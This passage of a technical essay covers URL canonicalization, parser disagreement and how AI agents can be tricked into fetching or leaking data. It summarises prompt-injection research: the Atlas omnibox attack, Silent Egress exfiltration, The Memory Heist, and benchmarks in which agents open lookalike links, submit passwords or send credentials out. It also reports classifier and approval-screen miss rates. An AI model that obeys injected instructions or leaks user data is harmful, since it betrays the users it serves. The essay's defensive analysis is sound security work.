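The two files' names are still different after one decoding but become identical after a second. Berners-Lee forbids decoding the same string more than once for this reason. Programs break this rule by accident, typically because a framework decodes the path and the developer's code then decodes it again.

A security check is unreliable if it decodes a URL a different number of times from the server, because it then tests a name that the server never looks up. If the server decodes again after the check, the extra pass can also turn ordinary data into a slash or a dot segment. The safe sequence is to split the URL into parts, split the path into segments, decode each segment once, and then apply any rule about its content. Berners-Lee adds that a program should reject an encoded null byte unless it expects raw data, which is good advice given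 the null byte problem in Claude Code's sandbox.

Normalization changes much less of a URL than decoding does. A normalizer decodes only percent-encoded unreserved characters, and the percent sign isn't one, so `%2520` stays the same however often the normalizer runs.

### Names in other scripts and numbers with many spellings

For web addresses, the WHATWG host parser decodes any percent codes in the host, converts the result to ASCII (unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation), and then rejects the host if it contains a forbidden character such as a slash, an at-sign or a space. The check comes last so that it also catches forbidden characters that were percent-encoded, such as an encoded number sign, which a parser that checked before decoding would let through.

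International names must be converted to ASCII because the domain name system in practice works with ASCII labels. A label with non-ASCII characters is replaced by one that begins with `xn--`, so `faß.example` becomes `xn--fa-hia.example`. Older conversion rules changed the German ß to "ss", which gave `fass.example`, a name that could belong to somebody else. WHATWG's settings switch that behaviour off. They also follow Unicode's compatibility rules instead of the stricter IDNA2008 standard, and so accept a name consisting of a coffee-cup symbol. Two programs that both support international names can therefore get different hosts from the same URL, or one can get a host and the other an error.

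RFC 3986 has no rules for converting host names with non-ASCII characters to one canonical form. PHP's RFC 3986 parser rejects a host written in Chinese characters but accepts the same name when it is percent-encoded. The parser leaves the name encoded, so a validator would compare the percent-encoded name with its allowlist.

IP addresses are a worse problem, because the unusual spellings look like nothing in particular. An IPv4 address is a single number of 32 bits. The familiar form a.b.c.d stands for

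n = a × 256³ + b × 256² + c × 256 + d.

The address 192.0.2.1, which internet standards reserve for documentation, can also be written as the single number 3221225985. Many system routines accept this form, as well as addresses with two or three parts and parts written in hexadecimal or octal. A WHATWG parser also accepts all of these and rewrites each as four decimal numbers separated by dots.

RFC 3986 recognizes only the four-part decimal form as an IPv4 address. It treats `3221225985` as a name, so a normalizer that follows the RFC leaves the digits unchanged, even though the resolver may later convert them to an address. The RFC advises programs that filter by address to convert the address to a number first and compare numbers, rather than matching the beginning or end of the string.

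The two standards also differ on IPv6. In PHP's document, the RFC 3986 parser only lowercases the letters in `[2001:0db8:0001:0000:0000:0ab9:C0A8:0102]`, while the WHATWG parser shortens the address to `[2001:db8:1::ab9:c0a8:102]`. Neither form shows whether an IPv6 address contains an embedded IPv4 address, a case AutoGPT's check once missed, so the harness has to test for that on the numeric address.

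Under both standards, a final dot in the hostname remains after canonicalization. WHATWG treats `example.com` and `example.com.` as different domains, although certificate checks ignore the dot. An allowlist rule that requires an exact match with `example.com` will reject the dotted form, which is the safe outcome, but a blocklist rule that matches the same way would let it through.

### Three properties to test

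A canonicalizer N should satisfy three conditions, each of which a program can test automatically:

- N(N(u)) = N(u): a second pass changes nothing.
- If u and v are equivalent, N(u) = N(v).
- If u and v identify different resources, N(u) ≠ N(v).

Mathematicians call the property in the first condition idempotence. Denicola suggested wording for the URL Standard in 2017 saying that once a program has parsed and serialized a string, doing so again should not change it. Van Kesteren defended the goal in 2023, arguing that URL implementations without it have had "quite a few security issues". A client that parses the canonical string is making a second pass, so if that pass changes the host, the client will contact a host that nobody checked.

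The URL Standard's own serializer once produced some URLs that gained a host when parsed again. These URLs had no host and their path began with an empty segment, so the written path started with two slashes and looked like the beginning of an authority. Van Kesteren fixed this in 2020 by making the serializer insert a slash and a dot before such paths. Web addresses were unaffected because they always have a host, but the author of a fifty-line helper function could miss a similar case, as the standard's editors did. Running N twice on every URL and refusing any that the second run changes takes very little computation.

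Idempotence alone proves little. A function that keeps decoding until no percent codes remain is perfectly idempotent, and it merges the two files in the example above. The other conditions need pairs of URLs with known answers:

| Pair | RFC 3986 | WHATWG |
|---|---|---|
| `http://example.com` and `http://example.com:80/` | Same | Same |
| Paths `/%7Euser` and `/~user` | Same | Different |
| Hosts `192.0.2.1` and `3221225985` | Different | Same |
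| Paths `/a%2Fb` and `/a/b` | Different | Different |
| Paths `/Report` and `/report` | Different | Different |
| Paths `/data` and `/data/` | Different | Different |
| `http://example.com/` with and without a final `?` | Different | Different |

No canonicalizer can fully meet the second condition, because one owner can serve the same page from two domains and no rule about spelling can detect that. Berners-Lee therefore asks for as few missed matches as possible while "strictly avoiding false positives", in which a program treats different resources as the same. This priority suits an allowlist, where a missed match only causes a refusal.

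All three conditions apply only to the canonicalizer N, so even if N meets them, the agent still needs the regression test that records which host each client contacts.

### Four objections

A canonicalizer adds another parser to a system that already has too many, and canonicalizers disagree just as other parsers do. Example code from the PHP Foundation needs several extra lines to remove port 443, apparently because PHP's RFC 3986 parser doesn't know any scheme's default port. According to its tests, fluent-uri does not add a slash to an empty path "for now". Two libraries that follow the same RFC would therefore give different canonical forms of ordinary URLs.

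The same code should canonicalize both the allowlist and the URLs checked against it, because two libraries may canonicalize the same URL differently. Such differences matter less for the request itself. If the canonicalizer misparses an unusual string and takes the wrong part as the host, the check and the client still use the same host, so the agent is either refused or fetches the wrong permitted page. A misparsed URL can bypass the check only if the client parses the canonicalizer's output differently, which is unlikely because the output has a simple form.

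Rewriting can also merge resources that should stay separate. Developers who want tidy URLs may lowercase the path, collapse double slashes, sort the query or drop a final slash. Each of these changes is harmless on many servers, but on some it makes the URL identify a different resource. When that happens, an agent whose client gets the canonical string fetches the resource that the check approved, though perhaps not the one the user wanted. If the client gets the original string instead, the agent fetches a resource that the check didn't approve. It is sensible to make only the changes that the chosen standard guarantees are equivalent. Some programs, such as those that sign URLs, can't tolerate even those changes, so PHP keeps an unaltered "raw" form of each RFC 3986 URL for them.

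A host may change after it passes a check if a later component applies Unicode's conversion rules, which replace many characters with ordinary letters, digits or punctuation. *How does your URL parser handle Unicode?* (2025) reports that when the last letter of a well-known domain is a Roman numeral character, Python's `urlparse` returns the numeral unchanged, while JavaScript's `URL` class returns the plain letter. Birch (2019), in *Host/Split*, described how such conversions can make software parse a URL as one host and resolve it as another, and found the weakness to be widespread. Van Kesteren pointed out in 2022 that a pattern for recognising IPv4 addresses would miss one written with a wide East Asian full stop, although the URL host parser would accept it. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that attackers are using Unicode normalization to get past input checks and web application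 firewalls.

An agent should convert the hostname before checking it and let only ASCII through afterwards, so that later components have nothing to convert. Many agents can refuse any host with non-ASCII characters. If the allowlist contains only exact ASCII names, such a host can match an entry only because conversion replaced some of its characters, and very few legitimate links depend on that. Agents that need international names should store them in their `xn--` form. Conversion keeps lookalike letters from different alphabets distinct, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". It should, because names that look the same to a reader can have different owners, and the allowlist check can then distinguish them.

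The last objection is practical: canonicalization gives no protection if the client still receives the original string, as it did after vLLM's first repair. This mistake is easy to make. In PHP's RFC 3986 class, for example, `toString()` returns the canonical string and `toRawString()` returns the original.

A developer can make it harder to fetch an uncanonicalized URL by mistake by giving canonical URLs their own type. Only the canonicalizer can create an object of that type, and the fetching function accepts nothing else, so a call with a plain string fails either before the program runs or when the call is made. Similarly, PHP's designers decided that URL objects should not convert to strings automatically. If they did, comparing one with an unnormalized string would silently give the wrong answer.

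### Refusing or repairing

The procedure starts with a strict parse, which contradicts the robustness principle that many engineers learned. That principle, from a 1980 internet specification, is to be conservative in what one sends and liberal in what one accepts. Browsers followed it when they began to repair broken links.

In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that when programs silently accept faulty input, they do harm over time, because the faults spread and every new program has to accept them too to work with the rest. Their example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, and client developers had to work around the bug even though the protocol allowed such messages. Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance",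 in which a program reports a fatal error when it meets something the specification doesn't cover, so that somebody notices and fixes the cause.

In RFC 9413, Thomson and Schinazi distinguish guessing at a sender's intent from following precise published rules for faulty input, and they accept the second. WHATWG's URL Standard consists largely of such rules, so they are not rejecting its approach. If all software implemented the rules identically, a repaired URL would be as safe as a clean one. But an agent's components implement them differently, and Thomson and Schinazi consider the harm especially acute where security depends on agreement about meaning.

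Supporters of the advice admit that it assumes people can update the software on both sides. They also accept that flexible input helps non-experts, such as people who write web pages by hand. The Internet Architecture Board published the document with broad but not unanimous approval, because some engineers doubted that the advice applies everywhere. A draft had the blunter title *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*.

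The case for strictness is stronger for an agent than for a browser. Thomson and Schinazi want the error to reach whoever made the mistake. A person who clicks a broken link usually can't fix it, but a model can correct a malformed URL that it wrote itself. But when the model has copied a malformed link from a web page, that page's author never sees the error, and the agent may lose access to a working page. Refusing every irregular URL would therefore block too many working pages.

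A reasonable compromise is to refuse irregularities that affect where the request goes and repair those that affect only what it asks for:

| Irregularity | WHATWG parser | Better for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in the host | Lowers them, without an error | Normalize |
| Space inside the path | Encodes it and records an error | Repair |
| Wrong number of slashes after the scheme | Corrects it and records an error | Refuse |
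| Backslash used as a slash | Reads it as a slash and records an error | Refuse |
| User name before the host | Keeps it and records an error | Refuse |
| Percent code in the host | Decodes it and records an error | Refuse |
| IPv4 address in an unusual spelling | Converts it and records an error | Refuse |
| Tab or line break | Deletes it and records an error | Refuse |

Repairing the last six would also be safe if the developer followed the procedure exactly, because the check and the client would both get the repaired string. Refusing them protects the system if someone later forwards the original string instead. The refusal also creates a useful log entry, since an unusual address spelling in a tool call is more often an attack than a typing error.

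To apply this policy, the harness needs a list of the errors the parser recorded. PHP's WHATWG class returns this list and marks the fatal errors. JavaScript's built-in `URL` class doesn't, so a developer must also search the original string for the forbidden features. That search can only add refusals, and the decision to permit a URL must still be based on the parsed result.

### What a survey of command checks adds

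Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published in June 2026, examined how eleven open-source agents guard the shell commands they run and found gaps in ten of them. The eleventh, Continue, put commands in a standard form before checking them. In its default mode, it blocked or asked the user about all 24 test commands, but in automatic mode 18 of them ran or would have run.

The survey supports the case for canonicalizing URLs only by analogy. With both commands and URLs, a check on raw text fails when the next program interprets that text differently. The survey is good evidence that this failure is common in agents, but weaker evidence that canonicalization prevents it. Only one agent, Continue, used canonicalization, and the other ten differed from it in other ways too. Some did not check the command text at all, and others relied on a container that users could switch off. Continue also succeeded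 partly because it asked the user whenever a command was unclear, which is closer to refusing ambiguous input than to rewriting it.

URLs should be easier to canonicalize than shell commands, because a URL has seven parts with published rules for each, while a shell command is a small program whose effect may depend on the machine it runs on. A direct test would be to pass the 1,445 URLs that Ajmani and colleagues collected through a canonicalizer and count how many of the results still send two HTTP clients to different hosts.

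## Where the model's reading differs from the tool's

The parser flaws in AutoGPT and vLLM and the null-byte flaw in Claude Code's sandbox arose from disagreements between two pieces of ordinary software, not from a language model's interpretation of the address. But the model, like anyone who approves the agent's requests, can also misread a URL and be wrong about where a request will go. The evidence about such misreadings is more limited, consisting mostly of benchmarks and user studies, along with a published attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser.

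### Tokens instead of a grammar

A language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. Text is split into tokens based on how often character sequences occur in ordinary writing, not on URL syntax. A common sequence such as `.com` may be one token, while an unfamiliar company name may become four or five. The tokens don't mark which part of a URL is the host, so the model has to infer it from patterns it learned in training. Everything else in its context can influence that inference, including the user's request, the sentence that introduced the link and the words inside the URL.

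In the earlier notation, a parser computes A(u), which depends only on the URL u. A model's judgment is better written as M(u, c, r), where c is the rest of the context and r is the randomness in how the model picks its words. An attacker who writes a web page chooses u and part of c.

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the variation. The paper tested four malicious links 20 times each on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. A parser would have given the same output for a given link every time, but the model accepted the two undisguised links in 15% and 20% of the runs, and the two with a disguise built into the URL in 60% and 75%.

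A parser can be wrong too, but it misreads a given string the same way every time, so a regression test for that string keeps catching the error. Testing a model only gives an estimate of how often it errs. If n independent trials produce no error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a thousand trials without an error, the rate could therefore still be about three in a thousand. That bound applies only to strings like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

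The harness can parse the URL and give the model the host as a separate field, so the model doesn't have to find the host in the string. The model still has to judge whether that host belongs to whoever the link appears to come from, and most published tests are about that judgment.

### Trusting an address on somebody else's host

Kong and colleagues took malicious websites from public blocklists. They assumed the attacker controls such a site and can change only the subdomain, path and query of its URL. Some of their disguises put the name of a well-known site in one of those places. Others contained a reassuring phrase, such as a claim that this is a popular food-delivery service. Each link came with a short message from one of ten everyday settings, such as parcel tracking or weather, and the agent had to decide whether to accept the link. The researchers tested each of 12 models 1,575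 times in each setting, trying 15 disguises on each of 21 websites five times. The prompt warned the model about possible attacks.

The models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the links. The lower figure depends on how the researchers tuned the attacks. If a model accepted fewer than 10% of the links in some setting, another model studied the failed attempts and rewrote the disguises, for up to ten rounds. Averaging the published results over the ten settings shows how much this mattered:

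| Model | Links accepted before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 36% |
| Qwen-Plus | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | No tuning needed |

Real attackers can also practise on a model, so the figures from tuned attacks are a fair measure of risk. But they are a poor way to rank the models, because the more cautious models faced harder attacks.

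All 12 models are old. They include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and one of the newest is a DeepSeek model from September 2025. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on models released in 2026.

The benchmark also doesn't establish that the models misread the host. A model may identify the host correctly and still accept it, because it can't tell from an unfamiliar name that the owner is a criminal. The attacker can change only the subdomain, path and query, so the disguised URLs also leave out extra at-signs and most of the other oddities that make parsers disagree.

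The factors that affected the acceptance rate are still informative, because a parser would ignore all of them. According to Kong and colleagues, the models accepted 71.5% of links with reassuring phrases and 60.9% of links that imitated known sites. They accepted 82.9% of links in the weather setting but fewer in parcel tracking and food delivery, where money and personal details are at stake. They accepted links with subdomains of up to 20 characters more often than those with longer ones, but the length of the path and query made no difference. They also accepted newer endings such as `.link` more often than `.com`, although this could be chance, as the sample had only 21 websites.

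As a defence, the researchers built URLGuard, a small separate model that screens each URL before the agent can use it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, one of the models most easily fooled, on 280 labelled links, half of them malicious. In the nine settings not used for training, URLGuard reduced acceptance of disguised links by 81 percentage points on average, but it still let through 61% of them in the music setting and 70% in the weather setting. The training links used the same kinds of disguise as the test links. The evaluation included only disguised links, so it doesn't show how many ordinary links URLGuard would block.

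More recent models make a related mistake. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes how 1Password, which makes a password manager, tested eight models in 30 workplace scenarios with simulated e-mail, a browser and a password vault. In one scenario, an e-mail linked to a shared document on a host that began with the name of the user's company but belonged to somebody else. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall safety score at 92%, opened the link, fetched the real password and submitted it. It correctly identified the domain that controlled the page, but only after these tool calls, when it warned the user.

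The eight models' average safety score in this scenario was 13%, and all of them scored 100% after 1Password gave them about 1,200 words of general security guidance. This is good evidence that the wording of the context changes how a model treats a host. However, the guidance included a rule to read a domain from right to left before opening it, which addresses exactly the trick in this scenario, and 1Password wrote both the guidance and the test. The result is therefore weaker evidence that such guidance would stop other disguises.

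*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar gap between recognition and action in six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers rebuilt 363 scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, with the URL visible at every step. The agents made the payment, submitted the password or took some other harmful final step on 11% to 35% of the sites, depending on the model. When asked whether each site was a scam, the same models recognised 88% to 100% of them. The evidence of fraud was on the pages themselves, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models read URLs.

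None of these tests compares the host a model names in an awkward URL with the host that an HTTP client contacts. The two probably differ sometimes, since even purpose-built parsers disagree about a backslash before an at-sign, but this is an inference. An attacker would gain from such a disagreement only if the agent relied on the model to approve the URL.

### When a failed URL becomes an instruction

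Software sometimes has to decide whether a string is a URL at all. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, a browser launched on 21 October 2025, had a single box where users could type either a URL or a request to the model. Three days after the launch, *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025), written for the security company NeuralTrust, described an attack on that box.

The attacker writes a string that looks like a link but is malformed, with a plain-language instruction where the path would be. When the user pastes it into the address bar, the browser doesn't recognise it as a URL. Many browsers would then search the web for the text, but SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say* explains that Atlas by default sent it to ChatGPT as a prompt. In Jordà's demonstration, the agent followed the instruction and opened NeuralTrust's website, although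 the apparent link began with a different domain.

The attack works only if the user copies and pastes the string. Futurism pointed out that earlier attacks through web pages did not require this. An attacker could get users to do it with a "copy link" button, since few people read what such a button puts on their clipboard. Jordà also warned that an instruction could make the agent delete files from the user's Google Drive, but only demonstrated making it open a page.

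The flaw is serious because developers train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text from web pages, but the same text in the address box counted as the user's own request. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher on its security team tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences compare actions with what the user wants, and here the user appeared to want this. A program that treats a failed URL as the user's prompt gives an attacker a similar advantage.

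OpenAI does not seem to have replied to the finding directly. Jordà discovered and published the flaw on the same day, which left the company no time to prepare a fix. The Hacker News (2025) quoted OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, calling prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", but he was speaking about prompt injection in general. That December, OpenAI announced a security update for the Atlas agent, with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, in response to attacks that its own automated testing had found. The same month, Fortune (2025) quoted the company's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

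OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, which run to March 2026, mention no change in how the address box handles a failed URL. OpenAI may have changed this without announcing it, since several entries list only "bug fixes". One documented change, in January 2026, went in the opposite direction from Jordà's recommendation. It added an automatic mode that chooses between ChatGPT and Google based on what the user types, so Atlas still had to infer what the text was for.

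In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire Atlas, with 9 August as the target date (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). Its browsing features moved into the ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser and can also use one on OpenAI's servers. An auditor of that app would have to retest what happens when a user pastes a malformed link.

Jordà's best recommendation is that a string which fails as a URL should never automatically become a prompt. The user instead chooses whether to visit an address or ask the model, which takes an extra click. Jordà also suggests removing instructions from URL-like text before a model sees it. This is less reliable because the program must first recognise the instructions. The reassuring phrases in Kong and colleagues' benchmark contain no commands and appear in valid URLs.

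The same flaw could appear in any harness that refuses irregular URLs. A refusal protects the agent only if nothing else then acts on the string. The safest response to a bad tool call is a fixed error message that doesn't repeat the URL. If the harness must show the string to the model again, it should keep the record of where the string came from, so that it never presents text from a web page as something the user typed.

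### What a person sees before approving

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts at 97%, up from Anthropic's earlier figure of 93%. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts.

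In a direct test of this, reported in the same article, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

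The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, the commands were plainly dangerous, and a host name that differs from a trusted one in a single label would probably be harder to notice.

Even an attentive person can approve a request to the wrong host if the screen shows a different one. If vLLM had asked an operator to approve the host that its first validator extracted, the operator in the backslash attack would have seen the permitted name after the at-sign and reasonably approved it. `requests` would then have contacted the other machine. This example is hypothetical, but developers of approval screens can choose from the same parsers, so they could introduce the same mismatch.

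The timing of the request also matters. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, code from a project folder's settings ran before the user was asked whether to trust the folder. An approval screen for URLs could have the same flaw if it loaded the page's title or icon to help the user decide, because the request would leave the machine before the user had approved it.

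A useful approval screen would show the following:

| Item on the screen | Reason |
|---|---|
| The host from the exact URL object or string that the client will receive | The person and the client can't then be looking at different URLs |
| The registered domain in bold, and never cut off at the right-hand end | The right-hand labels show who controls the name |
| International names in their `xn--` form beside the readable one | Lookalike letters become visible |
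| Any unusual port, and a warning if the host resolves to a private address | The request may be going to an internal service |
| Any data that the request will send, including a long query | An approved host can still receive private information |
| Where the URL came from: the user, a web page or the model | A link from an e-mail deserves more suspicion than one the user typed |
| How far the approval extends: this request, this session or every tool | "Don't ask again" can permit far more than the user expects |

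The model's explanation of why it is requesting the page may also help, but it belongs in a separate, clearly labelled box. If the site's name comes from that explanation, the person is approving the model's reading of the URL, which may differ from the tool's. Link text that shows a description instead of the address creates the same problem.

After OpenAI's update of 28 October 2025, Atlas's permission dialogs clearly showed which site was requesting access. For an outgoing request, the user also needs to know the destination, including any new host after a redirect.

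An allowlist can handle routine cases without asking the user, who then has fewer decisions to make and is more likely to pay attention to each one.

### Letting a model refuse but not permit

The experiment with the 1,053 testers is also the strongest argument for using a model as a checker. Claude Code's auto mode sends each tool call to a classifier, a model meant to spot dangerous actions. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had let through. Its performance did not change with session length.

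A model can catch problems that a host comparison misses. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. A validator that only checks hosts would have allowed the upload if the site was on its allowlist, as code-sharing sites often are for coding agents. A model can also question a lookalike domain that every parser reads the same way, or a request unrelated to the user's task.

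Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the classifier would still have allowed 11% of the harmful actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks designed to get through, and it missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, it missed 7%. Those attacks were harsher than normal traffic, but a real attempt to steal data will be too.

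Anthropic doesn't want to rely on models alone, and writes in its account of how it contains Claude that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". In the exercise with the cloud credentials, it concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as a network rule that blocks the upload regardless of what the user seems to want.

A model can help check URLs without weakening the ordinary validator if it only has the power to refuse requests. Let V be the set of requests that the validator permits and M the set that the model accepts. If a request needs both approvals, the agent can make only the requests in V ∩ M, so an attacker who fools the model still can't make a request that the validator would block. If either approval is enough, the agent can make every request in V ∪ M, and an attacker who persuades the model can reach any address. A developer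 may set up this second arrangement unintentionally by letting the model decide cases where the validator refused a URL. The model also shouldn't supply the host for the validator to check, since its answer may differ from the host that the client contacts.

A model with a veto can raise false alarms. When Wu and colleagues asked their six models directly whether sites were scams, the models called between 0% and 9% of legitimate sites scams. At 6%, an agent that visits 500 legitimate sites would raise about 30 false alarms, perhaps without encountering any scams. A one-sentence warning in the agents' instructions reduced the number of successful scams but also made the agents less likely to finish tasks on legitimate sites.

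The false alarm rate can be much higher. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FraudSMSWalker*, gave nine agents a text message and the web page it linked to, but hid the URL. The agents cleared only 13% to 30% of the legitimate cases, often treating a login form or a payment box as proof of fraud. All nine were less accurate than a program that calls every page legitimate, which would have scored 52.5%. Comparing these results with those of Wu and colleagues doesn't prove that hiding the URL caused the errors, because the two studies used different pages and models. The results do suggest that a developer should measure false alarms on the agent's own traffic before giving a model a veto.

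A model that checks links should probably be given the canonical host, the user's task and the source of the link. It doesn't need the full text of the page that supplied the link, where an attacker can write anything that might influence the check. Running the check in a separate model call also keeps the conclusions of the model that requested the page out of the checker's input.

The harness should also limit retries. On a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but the rate rose to 5% or 6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A checking model may have the same weakness if the agent can keep rephrasing a refused request. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. An exact host comparison doesn't need such a limit, because it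 will refuse the same host every time.

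## Limiting an agent to addresses it has been given

Suppose the validator, the HTTP client and the resolver all identify `notes.example` as a URL's host, and every parser splits the query correctly. If the query contains the user's home address, the request still sends that address to whoever runs `notes.example`. In the earlier notation, A(u) and B(u) are the same host, and the policy may permit that host.

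Canonicalization can't stop an agent from leaking private data in a URL, because a canonical URL can hold a secret as easily as any other. The harness has to check where the URL came from. A URL that the model put together during the conversation can contain private data, but one written in full by somebody without access to that data can't, except by coincidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built rules on this difference. Anthropic checks whether the URL is already in the conversation, and OpenAI checks whether it is already on the public web.

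### An agent misled into using its own access

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily the author of a web page can get an agent to build such a URL. It treats the agent as a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program that is tricked into misusing its authority by someone who has less. The user lets the agent make web requests. The page's author has no such permission, but can write text that leads the agent to make a request for them.

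Lan and colleagues tested an agent running on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with an invented secret in its context. The user asked only for a summary of a page. The harness fetched the page and put its text and metadata straight into the model's context, including an instruction to send the secret to a collection server. The researchers placed the instruction in the title, description, body or link text, had the agent reach the page directly or through redirects, and told it to send the secret in one request or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

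The agent contacted the collection server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless, so a safety check of the answer alone would have missed them. The agent never contacted that server in 120 control runs with ordinary pages.

According to the published rates, the attack worked in 238 of 240 runs when the secret was sent in a single request and in 185 of 240 when it was split into fragments. Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable, but it also defeats a filter that looks for a whole secret in one request. The paper's finer measure of this is hard to trust because the paper reports that sensitive data appeared within the first three requests less often than in the first request alone, which is impossible under its own definition.

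Lan and colleagues then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
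| Filter for suspicious URLs | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

Only the allowlist result is convincing, because the model tried to send the secret every time and the harness blocked every attempt. The filter for suspicious URLs, which the paper calls "redirect detection", blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings and certain words in the path, but doesn't examine redirects. The study's own attack URLs contained one of those words. Something else in the setup probably explains the missing attempts in the last row, because a filter that runs after the model has written a URL shouldn't change what the model writes.

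The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker, with the secret in plain view and almost no system prompt, so the 88% figure is not an estimate of the risk in a current product. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they didn't test any, and later results suggest the opposite. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* quotes Anthropic on a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which all 720 injection attempts failed against three newer Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, though Willison wants more independent confirmation. The contrast between the defences is more likely to hold for other models, since an allowlist in the harness works the same way whichever model wrote the URL.

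### Anthropic's rule and the links in fetched pages

Anthropic's web fetch tool, which developers can add to their own applications through the company's API, only fetches URLs that have already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that Claude may not "dynamically construct URLs", in order to reduce exfiltration. A URL can come from the user's messages, the results of tools that the developer's application runs, or the results of earlier searches and fetches. If an injected instruction gets Claude to add private data to an address, the result is a new URL, so the tool rejects it.

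A URL can count as "supplied by the user" even if the user didn't write it. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, pointed out when the tool came out that applications often paste untrusted text into the user's message. An attacker's link can get in that way, although it can't contain a secret the attacker doesn't yet know. Tool results are a more serious gap, because if a tool repeats text that Claude wrote, a URL that Claude constructed then counts as one the conversation supplied. Anthropic now documents this and offers a setting, `url_sources`, that lets developers exclude a particular tool or a whole source.

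Claude's chat app, which can search a user's past conversations, had a version of the same rule. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) found that the app accepted URLs from the user, from search results and from links in pages it had already fetched. The last source let Claude browse from page to page, but whoever runs a site chooses its links and can learn something from which ones the agent follows. Paul built a site that presented a request for personal details as a routine check on visitors, and recovered a name, an employer and a home town from the order in which Claude opened its links.

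None of those links contained private data when the site offered it. The data was in Claude's choices. If every page offers k links and the agent makes n choices, the server can learn about

n × log₂ k bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten choices among 30 links come to about 49 bits, which is enough for a short name but not for a document. A cap on the number of fetches therefore limits this kind of leak without preventing it. Anthropic's API has such a cap, `max_uses`, but developers have to set it themselves, and it starts again with each turn of the conversation.

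Anthropic has closed the loophole in the chat app. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the app's fetch tool no longer follows links it finds in fetched pages. Baba Aissa (2026) also reports a fix in *« Les gens leur confient tout », on décortique la faille*. Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

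Developers who use the API don't get this fix automatically. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the documentation, almost certainly postdates the fix, since its examples use Claude Opus 5.5, but it still lists earlier fetch results among the sources that the tool accepts by default. To get the chat app's stricter rule, a developer has to exclude those results with `url_sources`.

Under the stricter rule, Claude can read a report's contents page but can't follow its links to the chapters. It has to find a chapter with a search, or the user has to paste the link.

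### OpenAI's rule: is the exact URL already public?

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule for loading URLs that doesn't depend on the conversation. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public URLs and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load a URL automatically, for a page or for an image in an answer, the system checks whether that URL is in the crawler's index. ChatGPT loads the URL if it is there. Otherwise, the system either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

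OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but wanted something better, because a link on a trusted site can redirect to an attacker's server. It also reasoned that a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, which teach people to click through warnings.

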